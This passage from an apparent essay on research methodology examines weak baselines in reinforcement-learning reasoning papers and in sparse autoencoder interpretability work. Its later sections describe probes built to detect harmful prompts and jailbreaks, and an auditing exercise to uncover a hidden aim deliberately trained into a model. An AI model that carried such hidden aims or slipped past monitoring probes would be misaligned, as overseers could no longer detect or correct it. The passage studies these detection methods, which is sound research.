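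A conference could estimate β by sending papers with strong and weak baselines to careful and hurried reviewers and comparing acceptance rates. It could estimate κ by randomly varying reviewers' workloads and recording whether they open the code or question the tuning. Liu and colleagues warn that counting reviewers who use AI tools is not enough, because a tool can replace checking or support it.

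The two models also make different predictions about what happens when a reform ends. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, effort would start to fall again. In the game, the improvement lasts if enough authors and reviewers have changed. A conference could test these predictions by paying reviewers to check baselines for a few years and then stopping.

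## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: surprising results and under-reported starting scores

In 2025, several papers reported that language models became much better at mathematics after surprisingly crude training. One model improved when it was rewarded at random, and another improved as much from training on a single problem as from training on 1,209. In each case, the baseline was the same model before training. For such a comparison, researchers only have to test the starting model, not build or tune a rival method, but a poor test can make the starting model look much weaker than it is.

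Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a training method for problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above average.

### How a test can understate a starting score

A base model has mainly learned to continue text, and it often gives a correct answer in a form that the marking program can't read. In one multiple-choice example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model drew a box around the letter B. A program that looked only for boxes marked the base model wrong. On 500 science questions, this program measured a 30.6-point gain in accuracy from training. A program that could read both forms measured a gain of 9.8 points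 on the same answers.

Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, rereading the answers in this way removed 82% of the gain. The effect was close to zero on ordinary mathematics problems, where both models already used boxes, and on a larger pair of models. Lyu wrote new prompts for these tests, so the figures aren't corrections to any published score.

The prompt also affects scores. Finished assistants do best with the chat layout they were trained on, but some base models do better without it. Scores also depend on the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, which can leave it repeating itself. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature for nine models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* and found that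 accuracy could change by up to 15 points. A limit on answer length can also cut a model off before it finishes.

A comparison between the starting model and the trained model can be unfair even when both are tested with the same settings. Training usually rewards answers that a marking program similar to the test's can read, so only the trained model has adapted to the test.

### Seven widely shared papers

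Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven papers that had attracted attention on the social network X. In most of them, the starting scores were well below the scores from the models' makers or from standardized tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

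Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the models. Some of the official scores came from prompts that included worked examples, which the trained models did not get. They concede that this is not fully fair, but argue that training should at least beat an alternative that requires no training. A better test might also raise the trained models' scores. Prabhu also co-wrote *A Sober Look*, so the standardized scores are not independent of the critics.

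*Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), one of the seven papers, trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to a note by Graphcore Research, the paper reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, compared with 64.3% in the standardized test. The table shows what the gains would be if the higher starting score is right and the trained models' scores stay the same.

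| What training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Final score | Lead over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| A readable format | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |

The assumption seems reasonable for correct answers, because three other versions of the same model, also trained by reinforcement learning, scored between 76.5 and 79.4 in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Random rewards still appear to help, but the claim that they nearly match correct rewards becomes much weaker. They produce 74% of the gain from correct rewards with the reported starting score, and 47% with the standardized one.

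Shao's team investigated the starting score in a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. Meaningless placeholder text, used as a prompt, improved the untrained model by 19.4%, more than any existing prompt they tried. They acknowledged that this sensitivity to prompts leads different papers to report different baselines. The finding supports the critics, since the nonsense prompt improved the model nearly as much as random rewards had.

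The original version of *Spurious Rewards* also warned that random and incorrect rewards often failed on other model families, such as Llama. The February 2026 revision says that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability, and urges researchers to test their methods on other models. The ICML conference accepted the paper in 2026.

Another of the seven, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), reported that training on a single problem could raise a smaller Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Under standardized evaluation, the model's starting score was 51.7%. The October 2025 version includes experiments with a different problem, in algebra, that show where much of the gain came from.

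| Version of the model | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% |
| Before training, with one worked example in the prompt | 59.0% |
| Trained on one problem, rewarded for any readable answer | 65.4% |
| Trained on the same problem, rewarded for correct answers | 72.8% |
| Trained on 1,209 problems, rewarded for correct answers | 73.6% |

Adding a worked example to the prompt, with no training, recovers 63% of the gain from training on this problem. Training with a reward for readable answers recovers 80%, and the remaining 7.4 points depend on rewarding correctness. Wang and colleagues say that much of the gain comes from correcting the format.

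Unreadable answers can't be the whole explanation. Another language model, which looked for the correct answer anywhere in the text, scored the starting model at 35.8%, almost the same as the usual marking program did. So the starting model did fail to reach many answers, perhaps because about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. This was still a problem with how the model was run, since the right prompt fixed much of it.

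The paper's main claim, that training on one problem works about as well as training on 1,209, doesn't depend on the starting score. But it is less surprising if both kinds of training mostly teach the model how to finish an answer properly. The trained models also benefited from selection. Wang's team saved a copy every 20 steps, for up to 2,000 steps, and by default reported the copy with the best average on the test benchmarks, while the starting model had only one copy. This is the winner's curse again, although its effect is weaker here because successive copies are similar.

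### Retesting the models

Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided the main weakness of comparing published numbers by rerunning both the starting models and the trained ones. They tested every model on six mathematics benchmarks with the same software and type of machine, and chose the sampling settings separately for each model. They averaged ten runs on the three smallest benchmarks and three runs on the others. Repetition matters because AIME, a contest that many papers use, has only 30 problems a year, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

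Many of the retested models started from the same small model, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning generated by its much larger R1. Other groups had then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
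| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that most of these variants had not improved meaningfully and that only DeepScaleR showed robust, significant gains across benchmarks. However, FastCuRL scored higher than DeepScaleR on three of the six benchmarks. STILL-3 averaged six points more than the starting model on AIME 2024, so its training may have helped even though the result was not significant. Two other variants had been trained mainly to give shorter answers and were not expected to become more accurate.

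Base models improved much more. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5%, and one version of Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 83.9%. *A Sober Look* understates these results when its abstract says that reinforcement learning yields "only modest improvements". Critics can also gain attention by claiming more than their data support.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describes other ways to make a starting model look weak. One is to allow the trained model more attempts. A model that solves a problem on 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five (1 − 0.7^5), so comparing five attempts with one would show a large gap even between identical models. Another is to use a score that rewards guessing. On a test of facts, DeepSeek's R1 left 81 questions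 unanswered, while an earlier model without this training left 480. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), so the improvement did not come only from extra guesses.

Tu's team also retested published models under matched conditions. Open-RS3's score on AIME 2024 fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%. Of the 14 scores compared, eight had been too high and six too low. Because these scores are for trained models, they are better evidence that published numbers are unreliable than that baselines are weak. Tu and colleagues want authors to match the number of attempts, repeat each test at least three times and include a benchmark that the model can't have memorised. They consider the training effective but treat claims about better reasoning as provisional until these checks are done.

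### When the surprising results hold

Crude training seems to work mainly when the model could already do the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on mathematics and logic puzzles, using several kinds of reward. The table gives some of the scores for Qwen2.5-7B. "Operation" and "SynLogic" are sets of puzzles.

| What training rewarded | MATH-500 | Operation | SynLogic |
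|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 27.2% | 1.5% |
| Correct answers | 71.0% | 82.4% | 42.6% |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 57.5% | 53.6% | 10.2% |
| Incorrect answers | 57.0% | 60.8% | 0.0% |
| A readable format | 55.3% | 37.2% | 1.5% |

Wu and colleagues measured how well a model suited a task by whether it found the answer at least once in many attempts. By this measure, Qwen was already good at MATH-500 and Operation but poor at SynLogic. The results of training on a single problem, or only on wrong attempts, followed a similar pattern. Rewarding correct answers worked best almost everywhere, including on tasks where the substitutes mostly failed.

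This study has the fault Chandak and colleagues described. Its starting score on MATH-500 is 40.8%, while Hochlehnert's team measured 64.6% for the same model. All three substitute rewards left the model below 64.6%, so on mathematics they may only have recovered points lost because of how the model was tested. The measure of suitability can't rule this out. Suppose a model can always find the right answer but gives it in readable form only 40% of the time. It will score 40% with one attempt and 98% with eight (1 − 0.6^8), as a model with latent ability would. The SynLogic results are more convincing evidence of learning, because a reward for format alone added nothing there.

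Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to memorised test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only when training rewarded correct answers. Wu and colleagues reply that random rewards also helped on the Operation puzzles, where they found no sign of memorisation.

Shao and colleagues blame the training algorithm, GRPO, which stops encouraging a word once its probability has risen by a set proportion, such as 20%. A word with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but a word at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw this drift in a simple choice between two equally good options, but not with a more standard algorithm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026),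 a review of this debate, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and versions of the algorithm.

### Evidence that the training works

The criticism applies to particular papers and mostly to small, openly available models, and it doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails to improve reasoning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with its trained version using the same prompt, temperature and length limit. They removed copies of older test problems from the training data and used separate problems to choose the checkpoint. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems and from 71.1% to 84.4% on MATH-500.

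Their experiments also include stronger baselines than the unmodified base model. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its AIME score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. They also tried a method from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), which found that a base model could nearly match a trained one on MATH-500 if sampling favoured answers with a high overall probability. The method raises each answer's probability to a power, typically four, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

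On MATH-500, this sampling method raised the score of Zhang's base model from 71.1% to 73.5%, far below the trained model's 84.4%. On AIME it gave no consistent gain. Better sampling therefore explains little of the improvement in these tests, although it might help more if answers were allowed to be longer. Whether training teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable is a separate question, and a model that solves twice as many problems on the first attempt is more useful in either case.

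### Attention as a reward

Chandak and colleagues report that posts on X about the seven papers received from about 100 to more than 3,000 likes and from about 50,000 to more than 500,000 views. Such attention could reward authors alongside peer review. It comes within days, before anyone has had time to rerun the experiments, and doesn't require a reviewer's approval. Lipton and Steinhardt had mentioned journalists and investors, but posts on X also reach other researchers directly.

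Surprising results spread, and a low starting score makes a result more surprising. The announcement of *Spurious Rewards* described "massive math benchmark gains" from random or incorrect rewards. A 21-point gain from random rewards seems to overturn what people know about learning, while a six-point gain looks more like a curiosity. An author who wants attention therefore has little reason to look for a prompt that raises the starting model's score.

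The seven papers aren't evidence that authors responded to this reward, because the critics chose popular papers and had no comparison group. Popular papers would tend to have weak baselines even if nobody sought attention. Suppose 100 groups make honest mistakes that lower their starting models' scores by different amounts. The groups with the largest errors will report the most surprising gains, and readers will share those papers most. Large errors would then be overrepresented among popular papers, much as publication bias makes lucky results overrepresented among published ones.

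Researchers could test whether attention also works as an incentive by following authors over time. If it does, authors whose surprising results spread widely should later report weaker starting scores than similar authors whose papers went unnoticed.

Haste probably contributed to the under-reported starting scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues blame rapid publication and races to top benchmarks for methodological shortcuts. Their standardized scores came out in April 2025, two months before *Spurious Rewards* appeared as a paper, so checking its starting score against them would have taken minutes. Convention better explains the starting score in the paper on one training example, because Wang and colleagues used the test software and prompt layout that Qwen's developers had supplied.

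A badly chosen prompt or a strict marking program lowers the starting model's score more than the trained model's, even if the researcher treats both models identically, so neither explanation requires researchers to favour their own method. But a researcher who likes a large gain is less likely to look for such faults.

Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release their trained models and every answer behind the reported scores. Readers could then mark the answers again on an ordinary computer, as Lyu did, without repeating the training, and check for some of these faults while a surprising claim was still spreading. But they would still have to rerun the starting model to find out whether a better prompt would have raised its score.

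## Sparse autoencoders: a safety research programme meets its baselines

The reasoning papers compared a trained model with a badly measured version of itself. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, researchers spent more than a year developing a popular method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), but seldom compared it with simpler tools. Many people hoped SAEs would help them find signs of deception or harmful aims in an AI system. Early in 2025, three teams, including several people who had helped develop the method, tested SAEs against simple baselines, and the baselines mostly did better.

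### Probes and autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A linear probe is a classifier trained on these lists. To detect requests for harmful help, for example, a researcher collects harmful and harmless requests and fits one weight to each number in the list. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and flags the request if the total is high enough. Probes take little compute, but the researcher has to choose a concept in advance and find labelled examples of it.

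A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites the activations *x* as a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*:

*z* = σ(*x* · *W*₁ + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *z* · *W*₂ + *b*₂

The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty of λ for each nonzero entry of *z*. For Gemma-2-2B, *z* might have 73,728 entries, with about 160 active at a time.

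Researchers call these entries features and usually have a language model label each one from the texts that activate it most. In a summary of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give the example of an SAE that, for a sentence about a quick brown fox, might return features for animals, colours, movements and pangrams.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2023, teams led by Bricken and by Cunningham reported that SAE features were much easier to interpret than neurons. Much work followed, and companies trained SAEs on large models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, later recalled hopes that SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally completely break down a model's activations.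 In the same discussion, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks wrote that many people had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which relies on an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's workings.

### What researchers measured at first

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check whether an SAE's features are correct. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, earlier work mostly relied on proxies such as reconstruction error instead. A new design counted as an improvement if it reconstructed the activations more accurately with the same number of active features, so the baseline was usually another SAE.

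Suppose a new design raises the share of variation that an SAE reproduces from 80% to 85%. Someone choosing between SAEs would want the new one, but someone who wants to detect harmful requests still wouldn't know whether to use an SAE or a linear probe.

Better reconstruction did not reliably make SAEs more useful either. Kantamneni and colleagues used the features of eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, to classify texts. Reconstruction scores had risen over that period, but the newer designs classified texts only slightly better, and the trend was not statistically significant.

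### Probing under difficult conditions

For their main test, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page. Their SAE probe was a linear classifier fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations, including the usual linear probe (logistic regression) and a small neural network. The team tried ten settings for each.

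They expected ordinary probes to win when examples were plentiful, because an SAE discards some information. So they looked for an SAE advantage under four harder conditions: few training examples, one rare class, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

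To measure the benefit of SAE probes, they simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and applies the one that does best on validation data to the test data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With few examples or a rare class, adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference on average.

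Validation data would have been misleading for the other two conditions, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage when labels were wrong, and it often did worse on unfamiliar texts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one feature scored 0.99 at identifying the phrase "living room" in English texts, but only 0.64 after the team translated them into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

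### Why the same researchers changed their minds

Kantamneni and Engels had published a more hopeful post a few months earlier, after a two-week project on about 60 datasets. In it, they recommended that practitioners add SAE probes to their toolkit, especially for when data is scarce or labels are wrong. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they described the paper's results as "substantially more negative".

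The paper covered nearly twice as many datasets as the post and used a more demanding test. The post counted how often SAE probes beat the best baseline, which was in 27% of comparisons, or 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. Those wins help a practitioner only if she can predict where they will occur. She apparently cannot, because choosing methods by their validation scores did not raise average performance in the paper.

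The baselines also improved. In the post, the team was excited by a feature that seemed to find ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled grammatical. They later found that logistic regression pointed to the same kind of mistake, although the single feature was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. The team had also used another feature to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space. They were able to find this with logistic regression too, by running it on a large collection of ordinary text and looking at which words it responded to most.

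A third reversal came when the team let the probes use every word of a text instead of only the last. The table shows how often the SAE probe won across 60 of the datasets.

| What each method could use | SAE probe's win rate |
|---|---|
| Both use the last word | 2.2% |
| SAE probe uses all words, baseline uses the last | 19.6% |
| Both can use all words | 8.7% |

A 2024 Anthropic study by Bricken and others had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Its baseline used all the words, but in a way that suited SAEs. For each SAE feature, the researchers took the highest value anywhere in the text, which makes sense if the feature stands for a concept. They did the same for each raw activation, which usually stands for nothing in particular. Kantamneni and colleagues instead built a baseline that learned which words to weight most heavily. Treating both methods identically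 had weakened Anthropic's baseline, much as giving every film recommender the same small dimension did. Kantamneni and colleagues could not confirm that this explained Anthropic's result, because they did not have its dataset.

They wrote that promising results had repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline, which was discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win". Like the author who stopped checking her baseline at 77, they had accepted some early comparisons that looked right, but they later rechecked them.

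### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released the SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used in their main tests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the team's own test in the post *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They wanted to detect prompts with harmful intent, including jailbreaks, which are written to bypass a model's safety training.

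They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they turned some harmful requests into harmless ones without removing the alarming words. For example, a training prompt might ask only how many words a harmful request contained, while a test prompt might ask the model to repeat the request in capitals.

An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. A probe that used about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few clean concepts would carry over better to new situations.

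To give the SAEs a fairer chance, they then trained them further on conversations that the model itself had produced, which the original training data lacked. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the score fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with the retrained ones, so the SAEs were discarding information that the probe needed.

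The SAEs helped the baseline by revealing a flaw in the data. When the team looked at which features separated the two classes, they noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They cleaned up the data before running the comparison, which probably stopped the linear probe from learning to detect question marks. The baseline scored 0.999, which left almost no room for another method to do better, although the team said that even coming close would have been a good sign.

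Smith and colleagues moved away from fundamental SAE research because of several results, including this one, and the team's later change of strategy went further. They cited the probing study, negative results on steering, and an attempt by Farrell and others to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless.

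### Steering

Researchers also use features to steer a model, changing its activations as it writes so that the text includes a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods for steering and for detecting concepts. According to the paper, no earlier benchmark had allowed direct comparisons between these methods.

AxBench took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in a larger Gemma model, from the automatic labels of existing SAE features. A language model wrote training examples for the methods that needed them. To score steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1 + ½ + ½)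 = 1.5.

| Method | Detecting concepts (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, introduced with *AxBench* | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
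| Counting words | 0.914 | |

Asking the model to include the concept worked more than five times as well as the SAE. Difference in means, which takes the average activations of texts with the concept and subtracts those of texts without it, beat the SAE on both tasks. But the linear probe, one of the best methods for detection, was worse than the SAE at steering, so which simple baseline is strong depends on the task.

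Much of the SAE's failure at detection came from its automatic labels, which *AxBench* acknowledges often described particular words and missed broader ideas. When the researchers used the training examples to pick a feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The detection test may also have been too easy to separate the better methods, since a program that only counted words scored 0.914. Choosing features with examples did not improve steering.

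AxBench's comparison of steering with prompting answers a practical question, but it leaves a safety question open because it did not include jailbreaks. Part of the case for steering is that users can get round prompts with jailbreaks. The researchers were also promoting their own method, ReFT-r1, although they reported that it lost to prompting.

Defenders of SAEs have concentrated on how to choose the features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to a concept in the input, from output features, which change what the model writes. Output features were significantly more effective for steering, while input features did little even when they looked relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the common practice of picking the features most strongly correlated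 with a behaviour did not give the best steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting.

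This comparison gives SAEs an advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen started with features that had good labels, while someone who wants to steer a model starts with a concept and may find no good feature for it. They also took LoRA's score from *AxBench*, which had used different concepts. When they reran prompting on their own simpler labels, it scored higher, so LoRA might have too. Their results show that *AxBench* understated what a well-chosen feature can do, but not that SAEs have caught up with finetuning.

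### Autoencoders with random parts

The earlier comparisons were between SAEs and other tools. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., ICML 2026) compares normal SAEs with SAEs that were prevented from learning properly. If the impaired SAEs also pass the usual tests, passing them is poor evidence that a normal SAE has found real concepts.

They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. This can happen because different sets of directions can rebuild the same data. Suppose a model stores one concept as east and another as north. An SAE that has learned only northeast, northwest and southeast has found neither concept, but it can rebuild both exactly by combining northeast with southeast to get east, and northeast with northwest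 to get north. The penalty on active features discourages such solutions, because they use two features where one would be enough, but it evidently did not prevent them.

The paper's tests on real activations used three kinds of deliberately weakened SAE. The first kept the features' directions fixed at random values. The second did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active. The third, the "soft-frozen" version, let directions change during training but kept them close to their random starting points. The table gives results for one common SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, from the paper's November 2026 version.

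| Version of the SAE | Variation reproduced | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random activation weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The last column measures whether changing an SAE's features can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still saying that Parisians speak French. The researchers also had a language model describe features and then predict from the descriptions which texts would activate each feature. Its predictions were 87% accurate for the crippled SAEs and 90% for trained ones.

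Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but their results support a weaker claim. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, so the 0.69 for detection and the 0.73 for editing come from different baselines. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. They also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons per measure, and trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at detection in 21, and at editing in 20.

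A coin toss would score 0.5 at detection. An edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5 on the editing test, which averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone. Measured from 0.5, the version with random directions kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage at detection but only about a quarter of it at editing.

The soft-frozen version may also have learned more than its name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to the starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with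 such a concept, detection fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

The results still damage the standard evidence for SAEs, because versions with random parts scored much closer to fully trained ones than they should have if high scores required real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising current evaluation methods, not judging SAEs as a whole. Any earlier team could have run the same check on its own design.

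### Concepts that nobody has named

The strongest defence of SAEs is that most of these tests used them for the wrong task. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a position paper, points out that in probing and steering the researcher already knows the concept. It argues that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's answers or an unrecognised predictor of patients' health. A linear probe cannot do this because it must be trained on labelled examples of the concept.

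DeepMind's experience supports this defence. Smith and colleagues found the stray question marks by inspecting SAE features, and were not sure they would have noticed them with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results from ordinary probes, but said the work was considerably easier with SAEs because websites already list labelled features. They also suspected their baseline would miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important in the data.

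But SAEs also need to be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. Marks mentions an exercise in which teams tried to uncover a hidden aim that researchers had trained into a model. SAEs had helped, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good baseline. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that SAEs might be useful for generating hypotheses, but it was unclear whether they did this better than methods that need no access to the model's internals. These simpler methods also avoid the large initial cost of training an SAE.

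Marks also objected to the DeepMind test. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because the test also depends on classifiers generalising better when they use only a few understandable concepts. If that assumption is false, the failure is evidence against a particular use of interpretability, not against SAEs. Smith and colleagues had become less sure of the assumption themselves. Nanda replied that safety researchers care about harmful intent, so if linear probes can detect it and SAEs cannot, that is still evidence against SAEs. He added that the large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

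A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* objected that the study had used the same layer of the model for every task, even though a concept might appear as a few clean features in one layer and be spread over many in another. A linear probe can combine the scattered features, which an SAE probe limited to a few of them can't do. The respondent agreed that this favoured ordinary probes somewhat but doubted that it made a big difference, and nobody in the exchange had tested it.

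More favourable results have continued to appear. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that partly suppressing SAE features gave more precise control over concepts than working with the base models. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether SAEs would beat difference in means or a prompt.

### Why the simple baselines came late

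Linear probes were several years old when SAEs became popular, so the baseline was already available. Lack of expertise probably does not explain the SAEs' poor scores, because people who had worked on SAEs ran several of the tests. Nanda and Rajamanoharan had helped create DeepMind's SAEs and some of the newer designs, and they took part in both the probing study and DeepMind's own. Korznikov's team had proposed an SAE design the year before. These researchers would have benefited from finding that the method worked, which makes their negative results more credible.

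Some evidence fits novelty bias. Smith and colleagues wrote that "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail", which describes researchers who start from an exciting technique rather than a problem. Another researcher commented on their post that interpretability papers had long underrated baselines. In 2023, this researcher's team had found that linear probes worked well for classification but badly for steering, while subtracting class averages worked for both. The result appeared only as one figure in a larger paper. The team did not test SAEs, which were just emerging. Two years later, *AxBench* found much the same pattern among the simple methods.

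An overlooked result is weak evidence about what the field rewards, though, and none of these critics blames reviewers or describes pressure to publish something new. If novelty was rewarded, the critics also benefited by 2025, because a paper showing that a fashionable method lost to a simple one was new. ICML accepted both Kantamneni's paper and *AxBench* that year.

The lack of an agreed task explains more of the neglect of baselines, at least for steering, because researchers had no common test for comparing SAEs with prompts before *AxBench*. It explains less of the neglect in concept detection, where labelled datasets were plentiful and Kantamneni and Engels assembled their first comparison in two weeks. Researchers could have run that comparison in 2023 if they had thought the question important.

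Researchers may have had good reason to skip baselines at first. When nobody knew whether SAE features would mean anything, it was sensible to start by looking at them. Comparing SAEs with a linear probe for a concept chosen in advance would have revealed little about a method meant to find concepts without being told what to look for. This defence is weaker from 2024, when companies were training SAEs on their largest models and new designs were appearing every month or two. By then, researchers were asking for a large investment based on what the method might eventually do. Kantamneni and Engels accept that ambitious ideas can take years to produce results, but they distinguish this from believing that current SAEs already work well.

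The published record fits an exploratory stage better than selective reporting. In the research on fluid equations, 76 of 82 comparisons favoured the new method. If SAE researchers had been hiding defeats in the same way, they should have published many victories over simple tools. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only three earlier papers in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, and two in which they had not. Researchers were mostly not comparing SAEs with simple tools. They may have avoided the comparison because they expected to lose, but the critics' surprise at their own results suggests otherwise.

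Enthusiasm better explains why the early comparisons that researchers did make were weak. Kantamneni and Engels accepted a good result for a method they liked without a reviewer encouraging them to.

Common tests now exist, so future papers can help to separate these explanations. If researchers left out baselines only because they lacked a task, new SAE papers should routinely include linear probes, difference in means and prompting. If new papers still compare SAEs mainly with one another, the missing task was not the main obstacle. However, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that researchers should stop using two of the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs.

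## Interpretability teams under pressure to show that their work adds value

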